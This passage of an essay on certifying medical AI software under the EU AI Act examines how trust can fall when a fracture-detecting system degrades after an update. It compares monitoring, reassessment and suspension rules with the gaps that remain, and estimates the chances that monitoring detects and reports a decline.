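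People can make such demands without being AI experts. Laux and colleagues describe the idea that nonexperts can judge how experts behave, including whether they argue reasonably and accept outside review. A developer that refuses to let anyone test its software on a particular group gives that group a reason to distrust it. A refusal is weaker evidence than a test result, since the developer might have other reasons for it, such as protecting patients' privacy.

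### How trust can fall when a system gets worse

Trust in a certificate is warranted only if that trust falls when the system gets worse. Suppose an update to software that detects fractures raises the share it misses from 2% to 6%. Someone has to notice the change, and someone has to restrict the software or withdraw its certificate. The news must then reach the people who rely on the software, in a form they understand. The table compares these needs with the AI Act's rules.

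| What has to happen | What the AI Act provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone measures performance after the update | Users must monitor the system and keep its logs, generally for at least six months | Logs may show what the software marked, but not which bones were broken |
| Someone reassesses the system | A substantial modification requires a new assessment | The provider may consider the update minor; for systems that keep learning, changes planned in advance don't count |
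| Someone restricts or stops its use | Users must suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk; a notified body must act on its certificate if the provider doesn't fix the fault | A self-assessed system has no outside certificate to withdraw |
| The people who rely on it find out | Notified bodies report withdrawals to the authorities and to one another | Doctors and patients may depend on the provider to tell them |

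Certificates from notified bodies also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the system, unless a new assessment supports renewal. Self-assessed systems have no renewal date. Their providers must keep the declaration up to date, but no outsider routinely checks whether its claims are still true.

The whole process may be unreliable even if each of these steps is fairly dependable. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of working, and failures at one step don't affect the others, the chance that news of a decline in quality reaches the people who rely on the software is only about 41%. Raising the chance at each step to 95% would raise the overall chance to about 81%.

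To do this, a scheme would need to check the software's answers repeatedly in real use against evidence such as later scans. It would publish separate results for different groups of patients, along with the results of doctors working without the software. The assessor's income should not depend on a favorable finding, and the scheme should set in advance an error rate at which the certificate lapses, so that a provider could not negotiate each time its product fell short. Doctors would learn of a lapse sooner from a public notice in the software than from an entry in an official register. The hospital would also need another way to read X-rays, or doctors might have to keep using software they no longer trusted.

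Such a scheme would sometimes penalize good software by chance. If 500 hospitals each ran the monthly check described earlier, with 50 X-rays and a limit of three errors, about 10 of them would suspend good software every month. If an update raised the overall error rate from 2% to 3%, each hospital would have only about a 6% chance of suspending it that month. A regulator that combined the results would have 25,000 X-rays and would expect about 500 errors before the update and 750 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.
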